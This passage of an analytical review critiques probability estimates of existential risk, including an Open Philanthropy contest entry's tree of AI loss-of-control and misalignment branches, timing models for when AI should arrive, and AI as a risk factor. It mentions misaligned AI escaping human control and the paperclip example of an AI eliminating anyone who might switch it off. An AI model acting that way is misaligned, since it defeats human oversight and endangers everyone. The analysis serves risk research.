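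The method of combining the causes matters much less for near-extinction. Tamay got 3.67% by adding the risks from each cause and 3.64% by treating them as independent. The total could not be below 2.6%, the risk from AI alone. The sum is the right choice because each share is supposed to count only catastrophes with that main cause. Tamay also guessed that 3.67% was closer to the truth, but on the grounds that the catastrophes are probably positively correlated. For example, a nuclear war might make biological warfare more likely. With the separate risks fixed, however, positive correlation increases their overlap and pushes the total below 3.64%.

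Tamay cautions that there is little evidence that skill at predicting the next few months or years extends to decades, and that the people most worried about catastrophe may be the most likely to answer the Metaculus questions. On the summary post, readers also discussed whether forecasters would give low estimates because nobody could collect points after extinction. One replied that a given user has only about a one in ten thousand chance of being alive in 2100, with Metaculus still running, and still caring about the points. Even a slight wish to be accurate should therefore outweigh the incentive to guess low.

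### From a Metaculus share to a 26% risk

In May 2023 the Metaculus forecasts were 38% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 46% for AI as its cause. The entrants multiplied them:

P(AI catastrophe by 2100) = 38% × 46% ≈ 17%

The contest's question assumed AGI by 2070, so they divided by the probability of that condition. For this they used 65%, based on a model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra:

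P(AI catastrophe, given AGI by 2070) = 17% / 65% ≈ 26%

The division is correct only if every AI catastrophe by 2100 happens in a future where AGI arrives by 2070. But the 17% also includes catastrophes from weaker AI and from AGI that arrives after 2070. If futures without AGI by 2070 carry a 10% risk of AI catastrophe, they account for 3.5 of the 17 points, because they make up 35% of all futures. Dividing the remaining 13.5 points by 65% gives a 21% risk in futures where AGI arrives by 2070.

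The two numbers also come from different sources. The entrants described Cotra's probability as above 65%, and the forecasters who gave the 17% may have thought AGI more likely than she did. If they put it at 90%, the result would be 19%. The Metaculus forecasts only run to 2100, whereas the entrants defined existential catastrophe over the next thousand years, which creates an error in the other direction.

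### Following one branch

The entrants divided AGI catastrophes according to four conditions:

- **Competition.** It is intense if AI companies or governments try to win at all costs for more than a year.
- **Takeoff speed.** A fast takeoff means that AI advances from AGI to far greater abilities within about a year.
- **Number of leading systems.** Either one system becomes dominant before a rival reaches AGI, or several AGI systems exist at once.
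- **Alignment.** A system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it fails.

Each later probability depends on the earlier conditions. For example, the entrants gave a fast takeoff a 50% chance under intense competition and 30% under mild competition. They then estimated how many of the catastrophes on each branch would involve loss of control, and how many humanity could not recover from. The most dangerous branch runs as follows:

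| Step | Probability, given an AGI catastrophe and the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Intense competition | 60% | 60% |
| Fast takeoff | 50% | 30% |
| Several leading systems | 40% | 12% |
| Misaligned AI | 80% | 9.6% |
| Loss of control | 70% | 6.7% |
| No recovery | 80% | 5.4% |

The last figure is the highest the entrants used for any branch, and their reasoning assigns it to this one. The product, 5.4%, is a share of AGI catastrophes. Multiplying it by the 26% chance of an AGI catastrophe gives a risk of 1.4%, about a quarter of the final figure for loss of control.

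On the same branch, people keep control in the other 30% of catastrophes. The entrants put the chance of no recovery in these cases at 55% at most, because they expected people who still controlled an AI to have ways of limiting the damage. These cases add 0.4% to total existential risk.

At the opposite end of the tree, competition is mild, takeoff is slow, and the single leading system is aligned. This branch accounts for 7% of the catastrophes, and people keep control of the AI in 99% of them. An aligned system could still help its operators wage a war or build a pathogen. If the chance of no recovery is 20%, the entrants' lowest estimate, this branch contributes almost 0.4% to existential risk.

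The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The entrants reported a fast takeoff in 40% of catastrophes and a single leading system in 54%, but their branch probabilities give 42% and 50%. The 64% they reported for misaligned AI matches their branch probabilities. The discrepancies are too small to matter much, though they suggest that some inputs changed between drafts.

### The results as conditional probabilities

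Adding up the sixteen branches gives the following split of AGI catastrophes:

| | Loss of control | People keep control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 22% | 23% | 45% |
| Recovery | 13% | 42% | 55% |
| *Total* | 35% | 65% | 100% |

The 22% is the chance that an AGI catastrophe involves both loss of control and no recovery. The 5.7% is the chance of such a catastrophe given only AGI by 2070. The entrants wrote both figures as the probability of existential catastrophe *given* loss of control, but neither assumes that control has been lost.

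The actual conditional probabilities come from dividing by the column totals:

P(no recovery, given a loss-of-control catastrophe) = 22 / 35 = 63%

P(no recovery, given another AGI catastrophe) = 23 / 65 = 35%

The corrected notation changes how the main conclusion reads. The entrants argued that the two probabilities of existential catastrophe are about equal, and recommended that Open Philanthropy pay more attention to AI that people still control. By their own estimates, a loss-of-control catastrophe is nearly twice as likely to be permanent, but other AGI catastrophes are nearly twice as common. The two differences almost cancel out:

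Loss of control: 26% × 35% × 63% = 5.7%

Other routes: 26% × 65% × 35% = 6.0%

### Which catastrophes the 26% contains

The model depends heavily on what the Metaculus forecasters meant by an AI catastrophe. The question's title refers to an AI "failure-mode". An attack by a terrorist who used an obedient AI to design a pathogen would probably count under bioengineering, and a war that began partly because of an AI system's advice might count under nuclear war. Yet the entrants assigned 65% of the AI figure to catastrophes like these.

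If forecasters were mostly thinking of AI systems that escape control, nearly all of the 26% belongs in the loss-of-control column. Existential risk from loss of control would then be 26% × 63%, or about 16%, almost three times the published figure. Wars and pandemics worsened by AI would add further risk, taken from the nuclear and bioengineering shares. The wording leaves unclear what forecasters had in mind, because a catastrophe could result principally from the deployment of AI even if the system did exactly what its users intended.

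The entrants counted a war or pandemic as loss of control if a misaligned AI started it, for example by spreading false information that led to a nuclear war. This prevents double counting within the tree. But the 6.0% for other routes then excludes all such cases, so it understates what safeguards on nuclear weapons or pathogens could achieve. For example, the entrants proposed giving leaders more time to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. That could also stop a misaligned AI from provoking a launch, but under their rule this benefit would count as a reduction in the risk from loss of control.

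One also cannot simply add the 6.0% as a new row in a table like Ord's, because the rows there for nuclear war and engineered pandemics already include AI's effect on those hazards.

The entrants' list includes outcomes that need not kill anyone, such as permanent totalitarian rule, a future locked into mediocre values, and competition that gradually erodes what people care about. The 26% comes from a question about deaths, so it excludes versions of these outcomes in which no one dies, and dividing it into finer categories doesn't add them.

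### How much the inputs change the answer

The entrants used single numbers throughout and acknowledged that using ranges might overturn their conclusion. Their starting figure, which evidently came from Metaculus's community forecast, is one of the most uncertain. Metaculus also calculates a forecast that gives more weight to people with better track records, and *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* uses that version. Its September 2023 table lists a 6.16% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, about a third of the entrants' figure from four months earlier.

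The following table keeps the 65% chance of AGI and the entrants' tree, and changes only the risk of AI catastrophe:

| Starting forecasts | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Given AGI by 2070 | Existential, loss of control | Existential, other routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants' figures | 17% | 26% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Entrants' AI share, rescaled from a sum of 132% | 13% | 20% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Weighted by track record, September 2023 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
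| Later community forecasts | 8.8% | 13% | 3.0% | 3.1% |

The second row assumes the shares had the same excess in May 2023 as in the archived set. The last row uses the 35% chance of catastrophe from Tamay's main question and the 25% AI share from Tamay's later one. Individual forecasts vary far more than the rows do. When Tamay's AI question was at 28%, the published range of answers was 13% to 54%.

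Changing the starting figure leaves the balance between the two routes alone, as the entrants pointed out. The share of catastrophes that involve loss of control does affect it. They supported this share with general reasoning about competition and alignment, and had no data for it:

| Share of AGI catastrophes with loss of control | Existential, loss of control | Existential, other routes |
|---|---|---|
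| 20% | 3.3% | 7.4% |
| 35% (entrants' estimate) | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| 60% | 9.8% | 3.7% |

The chances of recovery matter just as much. The entrants estimated that 35% of the catastrophes in which people keep control would be permanent. Metaculus forecasters thought that only 5% of nuclear catastrophes would kill 95% of humanity, according to a later copy of Tamay's nuclear question, and 8% of biological catastrophes, according to a figure beside Tamay's nanotechnology question. Replacing the entrants' 35% with 8% reduces the risk from other routes to 1.4%, a quarter of the risk from loss of control.

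That substitution is probably too severe. A permanent dictatorship would not need to kill 95% of people, and AI could make a pandemic much worse than the ones forecasters had in mind. The entrants imagined several pathogens released together at strategic locations, some aimed at crops. They also thought that losing 95% of humanity would prevent recovery, because the survivors could not extract the remaining fossil fuels without heavy machinery. Still, the near-equality of the two routes depends on the 35% figure, and the forecasters whose total the entrants borrowed appear to disagree with it.

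The entrants compared their combined existential risk, 11.7%, with two other estimates and thought it agreed well with both. One was the product of Metaculus's 17% for AI catastrophe and 68% for such a catastrophe killing at least 95% of humanity, which is about 12%. Both calculations start from the same 17%, so the comparison is not an independent check. The entrants had also already divided their figure by the chance of AGI, and dividing the Metaculus product by that chance gives 18%. The 68% has since fallen, to 45% in Tamay's question from late 2024 and to 30% in the later copy shown beside Tamay's main question.

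The other comparison was with Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10%, which covers only catastrophes from power-seeking AI by 2070. The entrants said their model gives less than 5% for that kind of catastrophe, even assuming AGI, so the two estimates of this risk differ by a factor of at least two.

### What a fixed total leaves out

Unlike Carlsmith's chain, the tree includes a common cause, competition, which makes it better suited to studying interactions in this respect. Competition affects both loss of control and the other routes to catastrophe because it changes how fast AI advances, how many systems there are and whether developers align them. But every probability in the tree is conditional on an AGI catastrophe, so the tree divides the 26% among branches without showing what would raise or lower it.

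For example, the entrants attributed 64% of catastrophes to futures with misaligned AI and 36% to futures with aligned AI. How much alignment would help depends on how often developers achieve it, which the tree does not contain:

| Chance that developers align AGI | Catastrophe if aligned | Catastrophe if misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 33% |
| 80% | 12% | 83% |

Both rows are consistent with the 26%, 64% and 36% figures. Alignment removes less than half of the risk in the first row and most of it in the second.

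The entrants seem to have overlooked this condition when they chose some of their inputs. They gave a 60% chance of intense competition, citing spending by AI companies and rivalry between the United States and China. This evidence concerns how common intense competition will be across all futures. If competition is intense in 60% of them and makes a catastrophe twice as likely, it should be intense in 75% of the futures with a catastrophe. Correcting for this would raise the probability of the branches with loss of control.

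### A reader's objections

A reader of the entry disputed its treatment of pandemics, arguing that early detection, quarantine, contact tracing and rapid vaccine production work against any pathogen. The reader therefore saw little reason to treat an AI-designed pathogen differently as long as people control the AI. The entrants replied that the danger of highly novel strains was not trivial. The reader then doubted that an AI below superhuman ability could produce the most frightening threats people discuss.

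This dispute matters for the 35% chance of no recovery. The entrants thought attackers would have a much bigger advantage than defenders, but they didn't estimate how much AI could speed up vaccines or detection. Familiar defences would help much less against several new pathogens at once than against one, so the size of the attackers' advantage depends on how capable the AI is. The contest assumed AI that could do the cognitive work of any professional, which makes the severe cases more plausible than weaker systems would.

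The reader thought everyone already agreed that AI should stay away from nuclear systems. The entrants had relied on an earlier estimate of a 0.38% annual chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and an 11% chance that such an exchange would cause a severe nuclear winter. Over the 47 years to 2070, these figures imply about a 1.8% chance of a severe nuclear winter with no contribution from AI. The entrants expected AI to raise this chance considerably but did not estimate the increase, which is the only part that belongs in an estimate of AI-related risk.

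The reader also said that Open Philanthropy already funded work on AI and biology, although the entrants had found none in its grants database. The reader objected, too, that the entry ignored cyberattacks. The entrants conceded that they had not thought about cyberattacks by AI under human control, and said they should have spoken to at least a few researchers instead of relying so heavily on published work.

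## Models of timing: catastrophes that delay AI, and AI that ends other risks

The scenario tree and the contest's question both assume AGI by 2070, so neither shows how the risk changes if AGI comes earlier or later. The date matters because a catastrophe can interrupt work on AI, and because an aligned AI, once it exists, might prevent later catastrophes.

### Catastrophes that stand in the way of AI

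In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, their entry to the Open Philanthropy contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) treated wars, pandemics and depressions as obstacles to AI. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour, with enough chips, electricity and robots to do it at scale. They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones, and repeated the calculation for 2100 to check that their method could produce a high probability.

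| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
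| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| *Product* | 0.4% | 41% |

The first five factors, about technology and manufacturing, multiply to 1.1% for 2043. The other five multiply to 38% and bring the result down to 0.4%.

The forecast is now mainly a record of one view from 2023. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists predicted dates for roughly this kind of AI ranging from 2027 to 2047, including a Metaculus median of 2032. It is too early to call the forecast wrong, since 2043 is still far off and the definition requires cheap robots as well as capable software. But the estimates for the technical factors rest partly on a belief that early AI would do little to speed up further progress, and advances since 2023 make such low probabilities hard to defend.

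Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would push transformative AGI past the deadline, which together give a 30% chance of derailment by war. Most of the 40% comes from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories made 92% of the most advanced chips in 2019. They argued that even a bloodless invasion would probably stop exports to AI companies, because the factories need a constant supply of foreign parts, chemicals and software. Moving production elsewhere would take years.

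They also expected AI progress to make war more likely. A state that saw a rival close to AGI might expect to lose its exports and its military position, and would have little time to act. Without this effect, they leaned towards roughly 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war. The combined chance is between 30% and 40%, depending on how much the two overlap, so AI accounts for zero to ten percentage points of the final 40%.

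In an online discussion, a critic pointed out that an earlier factor already assumes a massive expansion of chip production, so Taiwan would probably matter less and a war over it would delay AI less. The entrants called this a great criticism and said they might have relied too much on where factories are today.

### Does war delay AI or speed it up?

Every derailment factor is below 100%, so each can only lower the result. The same critic proposed adding events that could bring AI forward, such as an international race like the one for nuclear weapons, key discoveries by an expensive early AGI, or an economic boom. Giving each event a 5% chance of putting AI back on schedule raises the forecast from 0.4% to about 14%, and giving each a 1% chance raises it to about 3%. The entrants agreed that they had not allowed for such events.

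War could both delay AI and speed it up. The entrants' technical factors imply that 1.1% of futures are on track for AGI by 2043, and a severe war would delay three-quarters of those, a loss of 0.8 percentage points. War would offset that loss if it also sped up AI enough to produce AGI by 2043 in 0.8% of the remaining futures. For someone who thinks half of all futures are on track, war would have to do the same in three-quarters of the remaining futures. Treating war purely as a delay therefore makes more sense for people who expect AI soon than for the entrants.

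However, a short timeline also leaves less time for a war to break out. At a constant rate, a 40% chance over twenty years is about 12% over five. The entrants advised readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment figures substantially.

Whether a war delays or speeds up AI probably depends on what it destroys. Fighting that closed Taiwan's chip factories would delay AI for years, whatever governments wanted. A long rivalry that left the factories running would give governments a reason to spend more on AI and test it less. The 70% factor covers only the first possibility, so it is a poor guide to how war in general affects when AI arrives.

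The entrants gave a 95% chance that natural pandemics would not delay AGI past the deadline, and another 95% chance that engineered ones would not. They left out any pandemic released by a transformative AGI, because it would come too late to delay that AGI. They assumed a 10% chance of a depression over twenty years and guessed that half of depressions would cause enough delay to matter.

Multiplying the separate chances of avoiding derailment by war, pandemics and depressions gives 60%. But these events may overlap, since a pandemic could cause a depression and a depression could lead to war. If the separate estimates stay the same, the chance of avoiding all three would be 70% with complete overlap and 55% with none. The final forecast would stay between 0.37% and 0.47%.

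For AI arriving by 2100, the chance of avoiding derailment by these three rises to 84%, because AI could still arrive in time after decades of disruption. By the entrants' figures, then, most of these catastrophes would only delay AI. Delay lowers existential risk if people use the time to make AI safer, but it also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer.

### State risks and step risks

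McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, asked whether humanity should prefer superintelligent AI to arrive sooner or later. He used a distinction from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* between state risks and step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

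McAleese took the sizes of the risks from Ord's table:

| Kind of risk | Hazards | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Natural state risks | Asteroids, eruptions, stellar explosions | 0.01% |
| Human-caused state risks | Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, naturally arising pandemics | 0.31% |
| Step risks other than AI | Engineered pandemics, unforeseen and other anthropogenic risks | 8.4% |
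| AI | Unaligned AI | 10% |

He expected an aligned superintelligence to reduce all non-AI risks. It could protect humanity from natural hazards with new technology or by settling space, and help people develop dangerous technologies safely. Total risk would stop rising after superintelligence arrived, because either a catastrophe would already have happened or the system would prevent any more.

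The two kinds of state risk add up to about 0.003% a year. For AI, McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of additional alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. A year's delay would therefore reduce AI risk by about 300 times as much as it would add in state risk. He concluded that if there were no other step risks, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk. On Ord's figures, the total state risk over that period would be about 3%.

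The other step risks make the case for delay less clear, because together they are nearly as large as Ord's figure for AI. McAleese concluded that delay tends to help if AI risk is high relative to the other risks, and may do harm if it is low. However, the right comparison is between how much a delay lowers AI risk and the dangers humanity faces during that delay, not between the total risks.

Suppose people are about to develop a biotechnology that carries a step risk *s*. An aligned superintelligence that arrived first would remove this risk. AI would cause a catastrophe with probability *m* if it came first, and waiting until after the biotechnology would lower that probability by *g*. Waiting is better if:

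(1 − s)(1 − m + g) > 1 − m

which means:

g > s(1 − m) / (1 − s)

If AI risk is 40% and the biotechnology carries the 3.3% risk Ord estimates for engineered pandemics, a delay that lets the biotechnology come first has to lower AI risk by at least 2.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. At McAleese's rate of progress, that takes about two years, so a ten-year delay would be worthwhile but a one-year delay would not. If all the other step risks came during the delay, the required reduction would be 5.5 points.

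McAleese discussed speeding up AI so that it arrives before other dangerous technologies, but objected that this leaves less time for alignment research. He preferred to slow every dangerous technology while speeding up protective ones, which would give alignment research more time without letting another dangerous technology arrive first. He recognised that this would require cooperation that may be hard to achieve, and that war would make it harder.

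McAleese's estimate of one percentage point a year is a guess. Alignment research might slow as researchers solve the easier problems, or speed up as more people join and the design of the first superintelligence becomes clearer. He assumed that these effects would combine into roughly steady progress. He accepted an error of up to a factor of ten because the risks he was comparing differ by much more than that. They do for state risks, but not for step risks. Spread evenly over a century, the other step risks come to about 0.09 percentage points a year, only eleven times less than his estimate of progress on AI.

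Delay could also make AI more dangerous. If computer chips kept getting cheaper while the leading developers waited, more groups could afford to build a superintelligence, including some with no safety team. But McAleese thought that genetic enhancement might produce more capable researchers within several decades, and that they would help alignment more than AI progress in general.

Ord's figures may also understate the risk of waiting for AI. If they allow for an aligned AI ending the other risks partway through the century, they cover less than a hundred years of exposure, so the yearly risk before such an AI arrives would be higher than if they covered the full century.

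### When delay lowers total risk

A simple formula makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose that existential risks other than AI run at a constant rate *h* a year until AI arrives at time *T*. AI then causes an existential catastrophe with probability *m*(*T*). If it does not, aligned AI ends the other risks. The probability that humanity survives with its potential intact is:

S(T) = e^(−hT) × (1 − m(T))

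The first term is the chance of reaching the arrival of AI, and the second is the chance that AI goes well. Differentiating with respect to *T* gives the effect of a small delay:

dS/dT = e^(−hT) × [−m′(T) − h(1 − m(T))]

Here *m*′(*T*) is the yearly change in AI risk, which is negative while AI is getting safer. Delay raises the chance of survival when the bracket is positive, so the condition is:

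−m′(T) > h(1 − m(T))

If the other risks are 0.1% a year and AI risk is 10%, the right-hand side is 0.1% × 0.9, or 0.09 percentage points a year. Waiting a year helps if the extra work would lower AI risk from 10% to 9.8%, but does harm if it would lower AI risk only to 9.95%.

The factor 1 − *m* is there for the same reason as in Ord's Appendix D, and it makes waiting cost less when AI is more dangerous. The table gives the smallest yearly fall in AI risk that would justify waiting, in percentage points:

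| Other risks, per year | AI risk 10% | AI risk 50% | AI risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.0027 | 0.0015 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The first row uses McAleese's total for state risks. The second is close to 0.09% a year, the total of Ord's non-AI risks spread evenly over the century. McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year exceeds every threshold in the table, but only narrowly when the other risks are 1% a year and AI risk is 10%.

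Binder's 2021 model, *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, leads to the same condition. Binder also considered the case where AI risk falls by a constant proportion *k* each year, so that progress in percentage points slows as the risk gets smaller. Delay then stops helping when AI risk reaches:

m = h / (h + k)

With *h* at 0.1% and *k* at 10%, this is about 1%. If AI risk starts at 10%, the best policy is to wait 23 years, which raises the chance of survival from 90% to 97%. The wait should end eventually even if AI is still very dangerous, because a constant background risk makes extinction certain in the long run, and any chance of success is better than that.

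A government deciding when to launch AI may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it thought nuclear war had a 1% chance of destroying it each year, its best choice under the same formula would be to launch once AI risk fell to 9%. Nuclear danger can therefore raise AI risk even without a war, because it makes governments less willing to wait.

Binder worried that publishing a safety technique might backfire for this reason. Suppose AI risk is 12%, and a new technique lowers it to 8%. The government launches immediately, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 1%. But without the technique, the government would have launched about three years later at a risk of 9%, so the technique still makes humanity slightly safer. It backfires only if something would otherwise have stopped the government from launching, such as a treaty or a more patient developer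 launching first.

### When aligned AI leaves the other risks in place

The case for hurrying depends on aligned AI ending the other risks. To drop that assumption, let the other risks continue at a rate *h*₁ after AI arrives, and consider survival over a fixed period of *H* years:

S(T) = e^(−hT − h₁(H − T)) × (1 − m(T))

Delay now helps when:

−m′(T) > (h − h₁)(1 − m(T))

With *h* at 0.1% a year and AI risk at 10%, the results are:

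| Effect of aligned AI on the other risks | Remaining rate per year | Fall in AI risk needed to justify waiting, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ends them | 0% | 0.09 |
| Halves them | 0.05% | 0.045 |
| Leaves them in place | 0.1% | 0 |
| Doubles them | 0.2% | −0.09 |

If aligned AI leaves the other risks in place, humanity faces them whether AI comes early or late. They lower humanity's chance of survival but no longer affect the best date for AI to arrive, and waiting helps as long as AI risk is falling at all. If aligned AI would double the other risks, waiting helps even if AI risk is rising by almost 0.09 percentage points a year.

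McAleese avoided this problem by defining an aligned superintelligence as harmless in itself and powerful enough to eliminate every further risk. Under the weaker definition used in the scenario tree, an aligned system might still help its operator wage a war or build a pathogen. An estimate of how likely alignment is under the weaker definition therefore cannot be used in McAleese's argument without an estimate of how often aligned AI would make the rest of the world safe.

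*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a sceptical argument that relies on a similar assumption. According to this argument, catastrophically misaligned superintelligence would take over and make other problems irrelevant, while aligned superintelligence could solve them, so people should prepare only for alignment now and leave the rest for later. Even if aligned superintelligence could solve every problem, the argument would apply only to dangers that arise after it is built. If other risks total 0.1% a year and superintelligence is twenty years away, there is about a 2% chance that humanity never reaches it.

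### Economic models of AI extinction risk

Economists have asked how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. Growiec and Prettner calculate the risk from AI using four probabilities:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over important decisions from people. p₃ is the chance that its goals are misaligned from the start. If they are not, p₄ is the chance that the AI cannot correct its goals when they later turn out to be harmful. Setting all four to 50% gives a risk of 19%.

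Growiec and Prettner's model excludes catastrophes unrelated to AI. It compares AI takeover with a future in which people stay in charge, consumption grows by 1.75% a year, and there is no existential risk. Nuclear war and bioweapons appear only as possible side effects of rapid growth in an economy run by AI. With what they consider realistic risk aversion, Growiec and Prettner find that society should pay a great deal to reduce the risk from AI, and that if society cannot eliminate that risk, it might do better to give up transformative AI.

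Assuming that the alternative to AI is safe makes giving up AI look better than it is. According to a footnote, a small constant background risk would not change the results qualitatively if society discounts future benefits. That is reasonable for the highest discount rate used, 5% a year, but more doubtful for the lowest, 0.2%. At the low rate, a constant yearly benefit that lasts forever is worth 500 times its yearly value. A background risk of 0.1% a year reduces this to about 333 times. If aligned AI would end the background risk, only the future without AI loses that third of its value.

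Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, includes other risks more directly, but counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 if its launch goes well. A successful launch therefore cuts their yearly chance of death from 2.5% to about 0.07%. The 2.5% can include deaths from wars and pandemics, but most of it comes from disease and ageing, and he does not estimate the hazards separately.

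Counting deaths from old age makes the case for waiting much weaker. If every year of life counts equally and AI risk is 10%, a delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by more than 2.2 percentage points a year, about 24 times the threshold when only existential risk counts. If AI risk falls by a tenth of its level each year, as in Binder's example, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19% rather than 1%. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and people who want a long pause may therefore come from whether they count deaths from old age against waiting.

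Bostrom also reviews earlier economic models. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, humanity passes through a dangerous period when it can build weapons capable of ending civilisation but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth can shorten this period and improve long-term survival, even if it raises risk at first. In Jones's 2024 model, society chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same extinction risk each year. The acceptable risk rises greatly if the AI also helps people live longer.

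In many of his examples, Bostrom finds it best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before launching it fully. He expects safety research to progress fastest during the pause, because researchers can study the system itself. But the pause could be unusually dangerous, because systems close to AGI might spread bioweapons, enable swarms of armed drones, or provoke a major war. When he doubles the death rate during the pause, the best pause is only modestly shorter.

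According to an introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom had planned a second analysis of which timing would minimise existential risk, but left it for future work. The formula above gives a partial answer. Suppose AI risk is 10%, and the other existential risks run at 0.1% a year before systems come close to AGI and 1% a year afterwards. To reduce total existential risk, a pause then has to lower AI risk by more than 0.09 percentage points a year in the first period and 0.9 in the second. Pausing late is still better if safety research would progress more than ten times as fast in the second period as in the first. Otherwise it is better to slow down earlier, before AI has made the other risks worse.

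## AI as a factor that raises other risks

The last example assumed that the other existential risks would grow tenfold as AI systems approached AGI. The timing models do not include the evidence needed to tell whether AI raises those risks, or by how much.

AI need not be misaligned or very advanced to raise other risks. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen propose that the AI systems of 2022 and their near successors could be a risk factor in Ord's sense. They present the argument as a causal diagram with arrows from present-day AI to existential risks.

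### The causal diagram

The diagram starts on the left with present-day AI. Arrows lead from there to what AI changes: relations between states, between states and corporations, and between states and their citizens, as well as cybersecurity and social media. Further arrows lead to six sources of existential risk, including nuclear weapons, pandemics, environmental damage and unaligned AGI. Some arrows lead instead to general risk factors, such as poor political decisions, which make every danger harder to deal with. Colours mark seven kinds of causal link:

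| Link | Starts from | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Relations between states | Unaligned AGI; neglect of other dangers |
| Great-power war | Relations between states | Nuclear and biological risk |
| Malicious use of AI | Present-day AI | Biological risk; disinformation on social media |
| Changes in collective behaviour | Social media | Biological and environmental risk; poor political decisions |
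| Lobbying and regulation | Relations between states and corporations | Poor political decisions |
| Surveillance | Relations between states and citizens | Permanently repressive regimes |
| Carbon emissions from training AI | Present-day AI | Environmental risk |

AI can raise biological risk in three ways. Misinformation makes people less willing to accept quarantines and vaccines. Malicious people might use AI to design pathogens. Governments that feel threatened by their rivals might develop biological weapons, and there is little to prevent them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat Ord's observation that the international convention against such weapons had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

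In the diagram, cybersecurity has no direct link to any of the six risks. If AI makes cyberattacks easier than defence, the harm comes through worse relations between states. For example, a government that can steal another's secrets may think a nuclear first strike might succeed.

The diagram can help identify common causes even without numbers. For example, great-power war links nuclear and biological risk, so an analyst should estimate both separately for a world at war and a world at peace. The diagram also shows why a treaty that eased rivalry over AI could be worth more than its effect on the AI row alone, because it would also reduce nuclear and biological risk.

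The diagram cannot show whether AI raises total risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that AI could help people respond to existential dangers, but they deliberately left these benefits out. Even if they had added an arrow for faster vaccine development, for example, it would point to the same biological risk as the arrow for malicious use, and without numbers readers could not tell which effect was larger.

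The arrows also look equally important, but they are not. The paper cites an estimate that training one language model emitted 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Later models have needed far more energy, but even ten thousand training runs of that size would emit 3 million tonnes, while the world emits tens of billions of tonnes a year. This arrow represents a real effect, but one that could hardly change the risk of an existential climate catastrophe.

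Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively rank AI's effects by how many risks each one influences. They rank relations between states as most important because these affect five of the six risks, whereas relations between states and citizens affect only one, permanent repression. They call such conclusions speculative, and one reason for caution is that a count ignores how likely each risk is. Ord estimates the risk at 2% for "other anthropogenic risks", which include dystopias, and 0.1% for nuclear war. If dystopias make up half of that 2%, AI surveillance that made them a tenth more likely would add 0.1 percentage points to total risk, as much as doubling the risk from nuclear war.

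### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most of the diagram's arrows lead to separate catastrophes. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, asks what happens if the harms instead build on one another. She contrasts two hypotheses:

- **Decisive risk** comes from an abrupt, large-scale event. In the standard example, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources and eliminates anyone who might switch it off.
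- **Accumulative risk** comes from a series of smaller disruptions. Each one leaves society less able to cope with the next, until some further shock causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER" after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation, and infringement of rights. It unfolds as follows:

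1. AI-generated fakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate almost impossible. Governments use AI to watch their citizens, who stop speaking freely and lose trust in institutions.
2. Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people come to own over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy splits into an American and a Chinese bloc.
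3. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack essential services. Small laboratories use AI to develop more dangerous pathogens.
4. An AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse, and riots follow.
5. People who no longer trust official information do not cooperate with efforts to restore order. Errors in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications.
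6. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

This scenario could happen without any misaligned AI, because the criminals, governments and companies could each have systems that do what they ask. No single step looks like an existential catastrophe when it begins, so someone assessing the steps separately might class them all as ordinary social problems.

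### Giving AI a single row

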